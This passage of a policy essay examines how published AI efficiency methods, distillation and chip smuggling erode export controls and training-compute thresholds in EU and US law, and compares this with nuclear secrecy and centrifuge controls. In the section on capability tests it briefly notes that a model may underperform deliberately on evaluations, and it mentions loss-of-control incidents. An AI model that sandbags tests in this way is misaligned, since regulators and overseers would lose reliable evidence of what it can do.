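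The models also need less and less hardware to run. In August 2026, a version of Qwen with 27 billion parameters scored one point below an updated DeepSeek V4 Pro with 1.7 trillion, according to Willison's *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* (2026). Willison runs the smaller model on a laptop. It may be weaker than its score suggests, but its users don't need a cluster or any knowledge of how to train it.

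### Other explanations for catching up

Published methods clearly helped, since DeepSeek cites the papers it built on. But Chinese developers also had other sources of knowledge and compute.

Distillation lets a developer benefit from the compute behind a stronger model without owning the chips. DeepSeek says it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but found that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. V3 may therefore have learned from those models indirectly. DeepSeek denies deliberately adding such answers in the last phase of pre-training. Egan reports a widespread belief that R1 drew on OpenAI's know-how, either through distillation or informal conversations between engineers.

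Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* that US agencies have since accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts say this is not the only explanation for the companies' progress. President Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling from Anthropic. The Decoder suggests that K3's poor results on cyber tasks support the charge. This is weak evidence, because a developer that spent little compute training its model for such tasks could get the same results.

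A limit on publishing research would not prevent distillation, which requires access to a model's outputs, because a company has to provide those outputs to sell its product. If distillation explains most of the catching up, Chinese developers would keep closing the gap almost as fast even if American developers stopped publishing papers.

Chinese developers may also have had more compute than one would expect under the controls. DeepSeek's H800s were legal when Nvidia designed them for the Chinese market. Smugglers have brought in other chips. There is no reliable public count of these, but Egan believes the smuggling has eroded the American lead. Chinese companies could also rent chips in other countries. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) points out that export controls on shipments did not prevent this, and the US rule on remote access has been in force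 for only a few weeks.

These gaps are hard to measure because export officials have limited ways to track a chip after its sale. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the controls rely on someone being able to verify who uses a chip, detect its diversion through third countries, and stop restricted companies from renting equivalent computation, but they provide no way to do any of this.

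Domestic chips probably explain less of the progress so far. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* cites an estimate that the production capacity of Chinese companies such as Huawei was 5.3 percent of Nvidia's in 2025 and would drop to 2.2 percent in 2027. Chinese output could still grow over that period, since Nvidia is expanding too. A few favored developers could also receive most of the supply, so the national total doesn't show how many chips any one developer has.

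### Measuring the effect of publication

No study separates the effect of published research from these other influences. The formula for a follower's delay, ln(M/L)/ln(g), helps explain why. If the compute needed for a capability falls tenfold a year and both sides have equally good methods, an eight-month lag implies that the leader trains with about 4.6 times as much compute as the follower.

If the leader has ten times as much compute, the lag should be 12 months, and something else must have shortened it by four months, possibly distillation or better methods, published or not. If the leader has only three times as much, the lag should be under six months, and the follower must be using its chips less well. Outsiders don't know the ratio or the rate of progress precisely enough to choose between these cases. Even if they did, they would still have to work out how much of the follower's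 knowledge came from papers.

Openness has also varied too little for a clean comparison. Chinese developers could read American papers both before and after the controls began. The leading American companies started to publish less around 2023, but chip controls, reasoning models and spending on AI all changed at about the same time.

Researchers could narrow the possibilities with data on each developer's total compute, including failed experiments and rented chips. They would also need to know when each developer first used a method and whether a paper describing it was available by then. They could then compare published methods with secret ones that gave similar efficiency gains. If followers adopted the published methods after three months on average and the secret ones after nine, publication would have saved them about six months per method.

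Such a comparison could still mislead, because companies are likely to hide their most valuable methods, which competitors also try hardest to reproduce. To account for distillation, researchers would need logs from the companies whose models were copied. They could also retrain a model like V3 without the methods it borrowed, though later parts of its design may depend on those methods. Most of the necessary records belong to private companies, which have commercial reasons to keep them confidential.

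R1 offers some evidence but can't replace such a study. OpenAI had not published how it trained o1, yet DeepSeek came close to its performance within about four months. A full description might have shortened the delay. But OpenAI had already shown that the approach worked, and DeepSeek could build on its own published work on reinforcement learning.

### Chinese research is open too

Knowledge now flows both ways between Chinese and American labs. Alongside R1, DeepSeek released smaller models for anyone to download, including two from Meta's Llama family. It had taught them to reason using about 800,000 training examples, most of them produced with its own models. DeepSeek's V3 report also includes suggestions to chipmakers about how future hardware could support its methods. Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights along with a technical report and key parts of its training infrastructure.

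*Who Does Withholding Delay?* says the Chinese government encourages this kind of diffusion abroad, and gives R1 and K3 as examples. An American rule against publishing efficiency research would not bind the companies that made these models. They would lose some American papers, but that loss would matter less as they invented more methods themselves.

If American developers stopped publishing but Chinese companies did not, the Americans could still read Chinese papers and apply the methods on larger clusters, which might help preserve their relative lead. Chinese companies could respond by keeping their own methods secret. But as long as Chinese companies kept publishing, a small group in any country could use their methods to train a dangerous model with fewer chips, so American restraint alone could not protect an absolute limit.

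## Legal thresholds written in training compute

The compute thresholds that lawmakers have adopted so far require developers to report on large models and, in some cases, test them, but don't ban any models.

### The rules in the United States and Europe

| Rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Main duties above it | How the number can change | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Notify the government; report security measures and safety test results | The Commerce Secretary could update it | Revoked in January 2025 |
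| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Notify the European Commission; test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents, protect against theft | The Commission can amend it | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on each new model; report safety incidents | The legislature can amend it, with yearly advice from a state department | In force |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Much the same as California's | A state office recommends updates yearly from 2028 | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |

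The American order was written for future models. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a detailed defense of such rules, states that no developer had officially reported a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP by July 2024.

The EU threshold creates a presumption that a provider can contest. According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text of the law as of July 27, 2026, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3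 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million.

The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and the Act requires it to do so when algorithmic improvements or better hardware make that necessary. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But in April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had not committed to a change, and the July text still has the original threshold.

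California gives its officials less power. Under the law's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required a state agency to update that bill's definition by regulation every year, according to LegiPlex.

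New York narrowed its law before it took effect. The original version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered models distilled from them for more than $5 million, according to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The amendment, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), adopts California's definition of a frontier model almost word for word and drops the distillation provision.

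Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster described it in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

### A capability slips below the line

Suppose lawmakers choose 10²⁶ FLOP because they expect models trained with that much compute to have a dangerous capability. The erosion formula implies that the capability would need less than 10²⁵ FLOP after about 2.1 years at g = 3, or after ten months at g = 16. A developer could then train such a model with a tenth of the compute that triggers the duties in California or New York.

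The EU's enforcement powers began in August 2026, two years after the AI Act entered into force. A capability that needed 10²⁵ FLOP in August 2024 would have needed about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP by August 2026 at g = 3, or 4 × 10²² at g = 16. The sixteen H100s in the worked case would take five and a half years to supply the amount needed at g = 3, and ten weeks at g = 16.

The EU presumption already misses some strong models. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with a third of the threshold compute, while Llama 3.1-405B, which V3 beat in DeepSeek's own tests, used almost four times the threshold. R1 is also below the threshold because it needed little compute beyond V3's.

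As algorithms become more efficient, the developers who can stay below a fixed compute threshold are mostly those catching up with the leaders. The largest companies usually keep training above the threshold, so they still report to regulators.

### Growing training runs cross it

A fixed threshold also covers more models over time. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year, which takes it from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in 1.7 years. In July 2024 they found only one model available in the EU whose developer had officially reported training compute above 10²⁵ FLOP, and estimated that there were a handful of others. By April 2026, according to Bertuzzi, observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold in the coming months.

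Many of these models are no longer near the frontier, and their developers don't have to be rich. Heim and Koessler estimated that the computing for a 10²⁵ FLOP run cost about $7 million in 2024, using an optimistic rental price. If chips have kept improving at the rate they cite, the cost is now about half that. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany have pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the threshold to 10²⁶ and review it periodically.

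Raising the threshold would reduce the burden but worsen the erosion. Over two years, regulators would have had to lower the EU threshold to 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP to keep matching the same capability at g = 3, or raise it to 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to keep pace with the largest training runs. These values differ by a factor of 144, so no single threshold can serve both aims.

The EU law is ambiguous about whether its compute threshold should fall or rise. Its amendment clause mentions algorithmic improvements, which on their own are a reason to lower the threshold. But the clause also directs the Commission to keep the threshold in line with the state of the art, and the law defines high-impact capabilities by reference to the most advanced models. Both are reasons to raise it. Heim and Koessler think the clause's reference to hardware efficiency may rest on a misunderstanding, since cheaper chips let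 more developers reach the threshold but don't make a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP more dangerous.

California's SB 53 is clearer. It tells the department to keep the definition on models at the frontier, and in the opening findings the legislature warns against burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. The legislature also acknowledges that these companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that the state may then need another law. The act can therefore still serve its stated purpose after an efficiency gain is published, but it was not designed to keep covering models at a fixed level of capability.

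### Compute that the count misses

Epoch AI argues in a 2025 article written with members of Google DeepMind that regulators could handle better pre-training alone by updating the compute threshold from time to time, but that other changes in how developers build models are harder to correct for. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute. Developers have since found ways to improve a model that add little to the official total or aren't counted in it.

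Training a model to reason adds little to its training compute. Epoch AI compares GPT-4o with o1-high, which OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. GPT-4o scored 48 percent on a test of PhD-level science and o1-high scored 77 percent, though the additional training likely took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Part of the improvement came from letting the model reason for longer when it answers, and no training threshold counts the compute this uses.

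The EU, California and New York all count compute used after pre-training, but they give each operation the same weight. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model pre-trained with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP might therefore perform like one trained with 2.5 × 10²⁶ or more. Even if post-training added 10 percent to the model's compute, the total would remain well under the California and New York thresholds.

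Regulators usually count only a distilled model's own training run, not its teacher's. Meta distilled the smaller Llama 4 models from the much larger Behemoth, and other leading developers also distill small models because they are cheaper to run. New York's original rule would have closed part of this gap. The EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which Epoch AI says the American order did not. Neither counted the compute for reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning.

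The thresholds can also miss developers who reuse existing models. In California and New York, a company becomes a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the New York law doesn't cover companies that only build applications on other developers' models. A group could also download an open-weight model, add a short period of reinforcement learning, and stay far below the threshold.

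Under the EU's 2025 draft guidelines, according to Pinsent Masons, a company that modified a systemic-risk model would take on duties of its own if the changes used more than a third of the threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. But the extra training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 used roughly a twentieth of that amount.

Software built around a model can also make it much more capable without further training. Epoch AI's example is Claude Code, which gives Anthropic's model access to files, tools and databases. In a 2025 paper on legal loopholes in compute thresholds, Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos discuss fine-tuning, reusing models and running them with extra compute as ways around the thresholds.

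### The threshold as a first filter

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a poor proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler accept much of the first point. More compute tends to lower a model's loss, lower loss tends to mean more capability, and more capability tends to mean more risk, but none of these links is reliable. They argue, however, that Hooker misjudges the purpose of the threshold, which is meant to pick out the few models that deserve a closer look. In their view, test results for those models should then determine which safety measures the developer must take.

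Laws in other fields also use thresholds to trigger further assessment. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether a contaminant exceeds a given concentration before it begins a full ecological assessment. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to assess their risks once they have 45 million monthly users in the EU.

Training compute suits legal thresholds because a developer can estimate it before training begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model. It is also harder to game than a capability test. A developer could train a model to fail a particular test while keeping the underlying ability, but cutting compute without changing methods produces a worse model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* points out, however, that regulators still rely on figures that developers report themselves.

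The filter argument is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds catch too many models. The developer of a harmless model above the line has to do some tests and paperwork, and the EU lets providers argue that their model poses no systemic risk. The argument is less convincing about models the threshold misses. A regulator may never examine a dangerous model below the line, and efficiency gains produce more of these models every year.

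Heim and Koessler reply that the link between compute and risk will probably weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. They also argue that the threshold doesn't need to fall faster than efficiency improves, because society may get better at defending itself against a given capability. Both replies are reasonable at g = 3. But at g = 16, a threshold becomes ten times too high in ten months, and the EU has not changed its threshold in more than two years.

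Their recommendation to count only pre-training is also out of date. They made it because fine-tuning usually used about 1 percent as much compute. A year later, Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months and could soon make up most of the total.

### Alternatives to a fixed number

| Remedy | Effect of a published efficiency gain | Cost to administer |
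|---|---|---|
| Lower the number on a schedule | The rule keeps covering the capability if revisions are frequent enough | High and rising, as more small developers come under it |
| Tie the number to the largest training runs | The rule keeps covering the frontier, but not older capabilities | Moderate, if developers report their compute accurately |
| Test capabilities | The rule keeps covering the capability if someone tests the model | High for each model |
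| Use company revenue | The rule still covers large companies | Low |

Scheduled revision works only if it is fast. To keep the threshold within a factor of two of the right level, officials would have to lower it about every seven and a half months at g = 3, and every three months at g = 16. Heim and Koessler suggested that US officials check the threshold at least every couple of months. California's yearly recommendations, followed by a vote in the legislature, are much slower. Frequent changes also make it harder for a developer to know, before a long training run, which rules will apply when it finishes.

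A threshold tied to the frontier could adjust automatically. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold one order of magnitude below the model with the most training compute. If the largest run used 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would be 10²⁶. This would keep the number of regulated developers small and need little revision, though one unusually large run could exempt many competitors. It suits a government that wants to monitor the leading developers, but each rise in the threshold would exempt more models with capabilities that once concerned that government.

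Heim and Koessler also consider effective compute, which adjusts a model's training compute for the efficiency of its methods and so would, in principle, correct for published gains automatically. They advise against using it in law for now, because researchers disagree about how to measure it and regulators would need confidential details of a developer's methods. The wide range of estimates for g suggests that measurement is still a serious problem.

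Capability tests measure directly what a model can do instead of inferring it from training compute, so they remain valid however little compute the developer used. They can also include the effects of distillation, reasoning training and tools. But a regulator can't run them before training, and a poor result doesn't prove that a capability is absent, since the testers may have prompted the model poorly or the model may have underperformed deliberately. The tests also require skilled staff. The EU's model evaluation unit had 36 people when its enforcement powers were about to begin, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

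Someone also has to decide which models to test. The EU has a scientific panel that can alert the Commission to systemic risks, including from models below the threshold. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* reports that the panel's members started work in June 2026 and have so far contributed questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about recent loss-of-control incidents. Any compute threshold would probably catch these two leading developers. Finding a dangerous model from a little-known group would be much harder, especially if the group never released it.

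Revenue is the easiest measure to check because companies already keep accounts. California and New York place extra requirements on frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, including publishing a plan for managing catastrophic risks. But the revenue test applies only to companies that have already passed the compute threshold, so it doesn't prevent efficiency gains from eroding that threshold. A company of any size can train a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP without it counting as a frontier model under either law.

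A law that used revenue alone could cover all of a large company's models, including distilled ones, but it would miss a well-funded start-up with no sales or a small group using published methods. New York will charge large developers for some of the oversight, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Small groups would have little money to contribute, and regulators would have more of them to find as methods improve.

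## The nuclear precedent: open physics and controlled materials

Governments have restricted nuclear materials and equipment for decades while universities have openly taught nuclear physics, so chip controls might also be able to coexist with open AI research. But governments kept some of the science secret, especially methods for enriching uranium. Enrichment is the closest nuclear counterpart to algorithmic efficiency, because a better method produces the same amount of bomb material with a smaller plant.

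### Physicists censor themselves

In January 1939 physicists in New York learned that a neutron can split a uranium nucleus. If each split released enough neutrons to cause more splits, the result would be a chain reaction and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in the city, wanted to keep further results from Nazi Germany. When he proposed this to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi answered "Nuts!", as Weart recounts in *Scientists with a secret* (1976).

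Szilard designed his plan to protect scientists' credit as well as the secret. Scientists would send papers to journals as usual to establish the date of their discovery, but the journals would delay printing. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would share manuscripts privately. Fermi reluctantly agreed to wait, and leading British physicists offered their support.

Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. It doubted that everyone would keep such a pact and feared losing credit and research money to whoever broke it. An American press release had also convinced the group that the most important result was already public. Szilard argued that the Americans should hold back anyway, since they could then read Joliot's results while he couldn't read theirs. His colleagues thought secrecy was now hopeless, and they published. Joliot's next paper, in April 1939, persuaded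 many physicists that a chain reaction was possible. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research began in both countries.

Secrecy worked better in 1940, after Fermi and a student found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which made it suitable for a nuclear reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold the measurement, but a senior colleague at Columbia persuaded him to do so. German scientists made their own measurements, overestimated carbon's absorption and chose heavy water instead, which was much rarer and which they never obtained enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's result might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

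That June the physicist Gregory Breit set up a system of pre-publication review, which meant checking research results for possible harm before they were made public. He wrote to scientific journal editors, who agreed to send him papers on fission. His committee mailed the papers to experts, released the harmless ones and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates. Within weeks he controlled all American publication on fission, without a government order. According to APS News (2024), when the editor of the *Physical Review* prepared to print withheld papers after the war, he judged that they revealed nothing beyond what an official report had already indicated.

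Breit had advantages that a similar committee for AI would lack. Nearly every important American physics paper passed through one editor's office, and German troops were defeating France while Breit wrote his letters. AI researchers usually post their papers online before any editor sees them, and they disagree about whether there is an emergency. Szilard had noticed that secrecy harms young scientists the most, because they have no reputation yet, and he suggested paying them extra for papers they withheld.

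### Restricted Data

After the war, many Manhattan Project scientists argued that there was "no secret to be kept." They said Soviet physicists could discover the same facts, so secrecy would slow a rival only slightly but would greatly slow American science. Congress was not persuaded, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a legal category called Restricted Data (Wellerstein 2012, *A tale of openness and secrecy*). It covers "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power, except what the government has declassified.

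Restricted Data can come from anyone, whereas other classified information in the United States must belong to the government or be under its control. Secrecy News' *DOE Classifies Privately Held Info* (2001) gives the example of a citizen who sketches a nuclear weapon on a napkin, which the government could in theory seize.

Officials had already found it awkward to censor outsiders. In late 1945 nine physicists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, worked out how it functioned from published papers and the official report. They wrote a book and showed it to the War Department. One chapter described a design principle that was still secret. Two reviewers at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory advised the department to make no comment, since pointing out specific passages would confirm that they were correct. The department asked for a deletion anyway, and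 the physicists agreed. A committee that reviewed AI papers would face the same problem, because asking inventors to withhold an efficiency method would suggest to them that it is valuable.

The main court test came in 1979. *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to publish an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, an antinuclear activist. The Department of Energy declared the article Restricted Data and won a preliminary injunction against publication. On appeal, the judges seemed to doubt that something Morland had worked out from readily available information could be a secret. Then similar material appeared elsewhere, and the government dropped the case after about six months. No appeals court ever ruled on whether the government may classify ideas that private citizens develop without its help.

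The injunction delayed the article, but it applied to one known magazine with a printing schedule. To block publication of an efficiency method in the same way, officials would have to learn of the paper before its authors posted it.

### Openness after 1955

In the 1950s the United States decided that it could gain more influence by sharing civilian nuclear technology than by hoarding it. Congress loosened the Atomic Energy Act in 1954, and in August 1955 the United Nations held a large conference in Geneva on peaceful uses of atomic energy. Governments at the conference released a great deal of information about reactors, nuclear measurements and the extraction of plutonium from used fuel, but withheld their methods of enriching uranium and designing weapons.

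The release made a civilian industry possible, but some of the knowledge also had military uses. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Seven governments responded by forming what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members (for the history of its rules, see Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Members agree to export items on a "trigger list", such as reactors and enrichment equipment, only if the buyer accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The rules are not legally binding, and each government applies them through its own export laws.

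The members have had to widen the controls more than once. In the early 1990s they learned that a country, widely understood to be Iraq, had bought unlisted industrial equipment and used it to make listed items. They added a second list, for dual-use goods, in 1992. In 2004 they adopted a "catch-all" rule for unlisted goods that might go to a weapons program.

The group also controls technology, meaning the knowledge needed to make or use a listed item. But the South African government's copy of the control list exempts information "in the public domain" and "basic scientific research." At first sight, this resembles the US policy of controlling chips but not papers.

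The public-domain exemption is narrower in practice, because it covers only published information and the governments that lead in enrichment prevent their engineers from publishing the sensitive parts. An export rule can safely exempt published work if secrecy laws keep the most dangerous knowledge unpublished. AI has no such laws, so an efficiency method becomes exempt from US export controls as soon as its inventors put it online.

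### Separative work and the energy it takes

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that can sustain a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 percent, and weapons typically use about 90 percent. Enrichment divides a batch of uranium into a small part with more uranium-235 and a large part with less.

Separative work is the standard measure of how much sorting this takes. A formula gives each batch a value based on its size and concentration, and the separative work is the combined value of the two resulting batches minus the value of the original. Producing a kilogram of typical reactor fuel takes about six separative work units (SWU), whichever machine is used.

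Separative work resembles training FLOP in that both measure the size of a job. But a better enrichment machine reduces the energy and space needed per unit of separative work without changing the number of units the job requires, whereas a better training method reduces the number of FLOP required.

After the war, the United States enriched uranium mainly by gaseous diffusion, which forces uranium gas through porous barriers thousands of times. Diffusion takes about 2,400 kilowatt-hours per SWU. Gas centrifuges, which spin the gas at high speed, take about 50.

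This let more actors run enrichment plants and made the plants harder to detect. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp, who notes that early American enrichment consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, he writes, a plant that could make enough material for one bomb a year would fit in a school cafeteria and run on a single diesel generator.

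American officials noticed the danger at the time. *The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr, 2015), a collection of declassified documents, includes a 1960 estimate that a small centrifuge plant would need about 4 megawatts, compared with hundreds or thousands for a gaseous diffusion plant. A year later, a chemist at Oak Ridge National Laboratory concluded that the chances of locating a hidden centrifuge plant were "very poor" because it would use little power, occupy a small building and hold little uranium. The data center with 5,000 H100s that Scher and Thiergart consider hard to detect would draw a similar amount of power to the small centrifuge plant in the 1960 estimate.

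### Closing the door on the centrifuge

The United States had tried centrifuges during the war and dropped them, partly because they kept breaking down. Gernot Zippe and Max Steenbeck, whom the Soviet Union had captured, made them far more practical. After his release, Zippe continued the work in an unclassified project at the University of Virginia and described it in an open report in 1960.

By then the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American nuclear program, was alarmed. In February 1960 its staff told other agencies that about 20 countries could build centrifuge plants. The AEC could classify American research, but Dutch and West German scientists were working in the open. According to the National Security Archive, officials worried that American secrecy would be irrelevant unless those countries kept their work secret too. An American government that wanted to restrict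 efficiency research would face the same difficulty with DeepSeek and Moonshot.

The AEC had an easier negotiation than such a government would have today. Only four Western countries mattered to the agreement, and all were allies. The Germans hesitated because secret nuclear research might look like a weapons program, which their treaties prohibited. Companies such as General Electric preferred to develop centrifuges without secrecy. Even so, by early 1961 the United States, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands had agreed to classify new work.

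The officials who made the agreement did not expect it to last forever. John McCone, the AEC's chairman, thought controls could "hold the line" only "for a while" but were "worth trying." British experts pointed out that a country could already build inefficient centrifuges from published research. An American negotiator told Congress that the aim was to classify further developments. The negotiations themselves publicized the technology when, after leaks, *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* ran front-page stories in October 1960 about a cheaper way to make atomic bombs.

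In the early 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for a Dutch company in the European centrifuge program. The agreement had kept the best designs from Pakistan for about 15 years, until Khan took designs back with him. Pakistan used them to make material for its nuclear weapons, and Khan's network later supplied Iran, Libya and North Korea.

Burr emphasizes that besides the stolen designs, Pakistan needed secret purchasing networks to obtain equipment from abroad. Export controls still mattered after secrecy failed because they made those purchases harder. Chip controls can work the same way against a developer that has read all the papers, though every new efficiency gain reduces the number of chips the developer has to buy.

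### SILEX

The United States used Restricted Data again in 2001, when the Energy Secretary decided to classify parts of an Australian company's process for enriching uranium with lasers (Federal Register, 2001). The company, Silex Systems, had been developing the process since 1992, and an American company had bought rights to it. The government had classified a few other private inventions before, including another laser enrichment technology, according to a correction the Federation of American Scientists made to its earlier coverage.

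The owners did not contest the decision. They needed the US government's cooperation to build a plant in the United States, so they had a commercial reason to accept secrecy. A university researcher with a new training method would have no comparable reason.

American regulators later licensed a commercial SILEX plant over the objections of arms-control groups. In *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, Acton (2016) explains why the risk was hard to judge. The owners expected their plant to be smaller and use less energy than a centrifuge plant, which might make a secret copy harder to detect. Foreign governments might steal the details, or the plant's success might encourage them to develop laser enrichment themselves. But if the United States had refused the license, Silex might have tried to take the technology to another country.

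No other country is publicly known to have copied SILEX, but this is weak evidence that secrecy works. The technology was still in pre-commercial demonstration in October 2025, according to Silex Systems' *SILEX Uranium Enrichment Technology*. Few countries would have much reason to copy a difficult process that hasn't yet made money when they could build centrifuges.

The overall pattern of openness looks like this:

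| Area of knowledge | How open it has been |
|---|---|
| Basic nuclear physics | Open, except from 1940 until after the war |
| Power reactors | Mostly secret until the mid-1950s, largely open since |
| Extracting plutonium from used fuel | Largely open since the mid-1950s |
| Centrifuge enrichment | Partly open until 1960; new work mostly secret since |
| SILEX laser enrichment | Key parts secret since 2001 |
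| Weapon design | Secret by law, with some leaks |

Nuclear export controls have coexisted with open physics, but not with open research on making enrichment more efficient. Today's AI policy restricts hardware but lets researchers openly publish methods that reduce the amount of hardware needed. Nuclear controls have never had to work for long alongside similarly open research.

### Did the controls work?

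In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argues that restricting technology can no longer stop the spread of centrifuges. He studied the history of centrifuge programs in about 20 countries. Fourteen countries had acquired centrifuges with minimal technical resources and staff, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). The basic 1960s centrifuge has stayed the same while ordinary manufacturing has improved, so nearly every state can now build a machine that once required the world's best workshops. Kemp dates this change to the 1970s and 1980s in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*.

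Other research suggests that knowledge spreads less easily than this implies. In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued that weapons work depends on tacit knowledge, which people acquire through practice and cannot fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with explicit knowledge, which can be recorded in documents. In The Independent, MacKenzie and Spinardi recall that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand people, many of them to work on engineering problems that the physicists had underestimated. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if designers stopped practicing for long enough, some of the ability to make nuclear weapons could be lost.

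An American experiment in the 1960s tested how much people could do with explicit knowledge alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory had young physicists with no weapons experience design a bomb using only unclassified information. Experts considered their design credible, but the physicists never had to build it, and MacKenzie and Spinardi would expect most of the difficulty to come at that stage.

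The two arguments can be reconciled, since Kemp is mainly concerned with a simple machine for making bomb material, while MacKenzie and Spinardi focus on designing the bomb. Kemp also accepts that a country has to know how to run a research program, and he thinks that Libya, and possibly Iraq, failed for lack of this ability. Iran's case supports both views. Khan's network gave it advanced centrifuge designs, which some historians regard as a head start. Kemp, as Burr notes, thinks Iran might have made better progress with the simpler centrifuge that Zippe had developed, which suggests that a more efficient design is of little use to a country that can't build it.

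Tacit knowledge probably protects AI methods less than it protects centrifuge designs. An engineer with a centrifuge drawing must still choose suppliers, make parts and find out why they fail, whereas published training code runs as written on anyone's chips. Running thousands of chips together takes experience that papers don't convey, but an actor with sixteen chips needs much less of it, and someone who downloads a finished model needs almost none.

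Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, despite how accessible centrifuges are. Kemp thinks this is because most countries that could build a bomb have decided that they value good relations with the rest of the world more. He therefore wants governments to spend more effort on countries' reasons for wanting weapons and less on restricting technology. Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, notes that American nuclear experts have disagreed about this since 1945 and doubts that one article will settle it.

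Controls on supply may also have helped by giving countries time to agree on the political measures. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, when most countries still could not enrich uranium. If every country had been able to build a hidden enrichment plant in 1950, diplomats might have had no chance to negotiate the treaty.

### Where AI differs

The most important difference is that a bomb requires a minimum amount of physical material, while nobody knows of a comparable minimum for the compute that a dangerous AI capability requires. A country needs kilograms of enriched uranium or plutonium for a bomb no matter how efficient its centrifuges are, and inspectors can search for that material.

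Enrichment also improved far more slowly than algorithmic efficiency. Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology* reports that the European centrifuge program raised the output of a machine from 1 SWU a year or less to nearly 100 by 2004. Counted from 1971, when the partners founded their joint company, that roughly hundredfold gain took 33 years, an improvement of about 15 percent a year. The compute needed for an AI capability falls a hundredfold in 4.2 years at g = 3 and in 1.7 years at g = 16.

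Regulators need to keep pace with efficiency gains. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2016) call for a review of the rules on enrichment exports every five years. If a centrifuge's output grows by 15 percent a year, it doubles between reviews. The compute needed for a given AI capability would fall 243-fold in five years even if algorithmic efficiency only tripled each year (g = 3).

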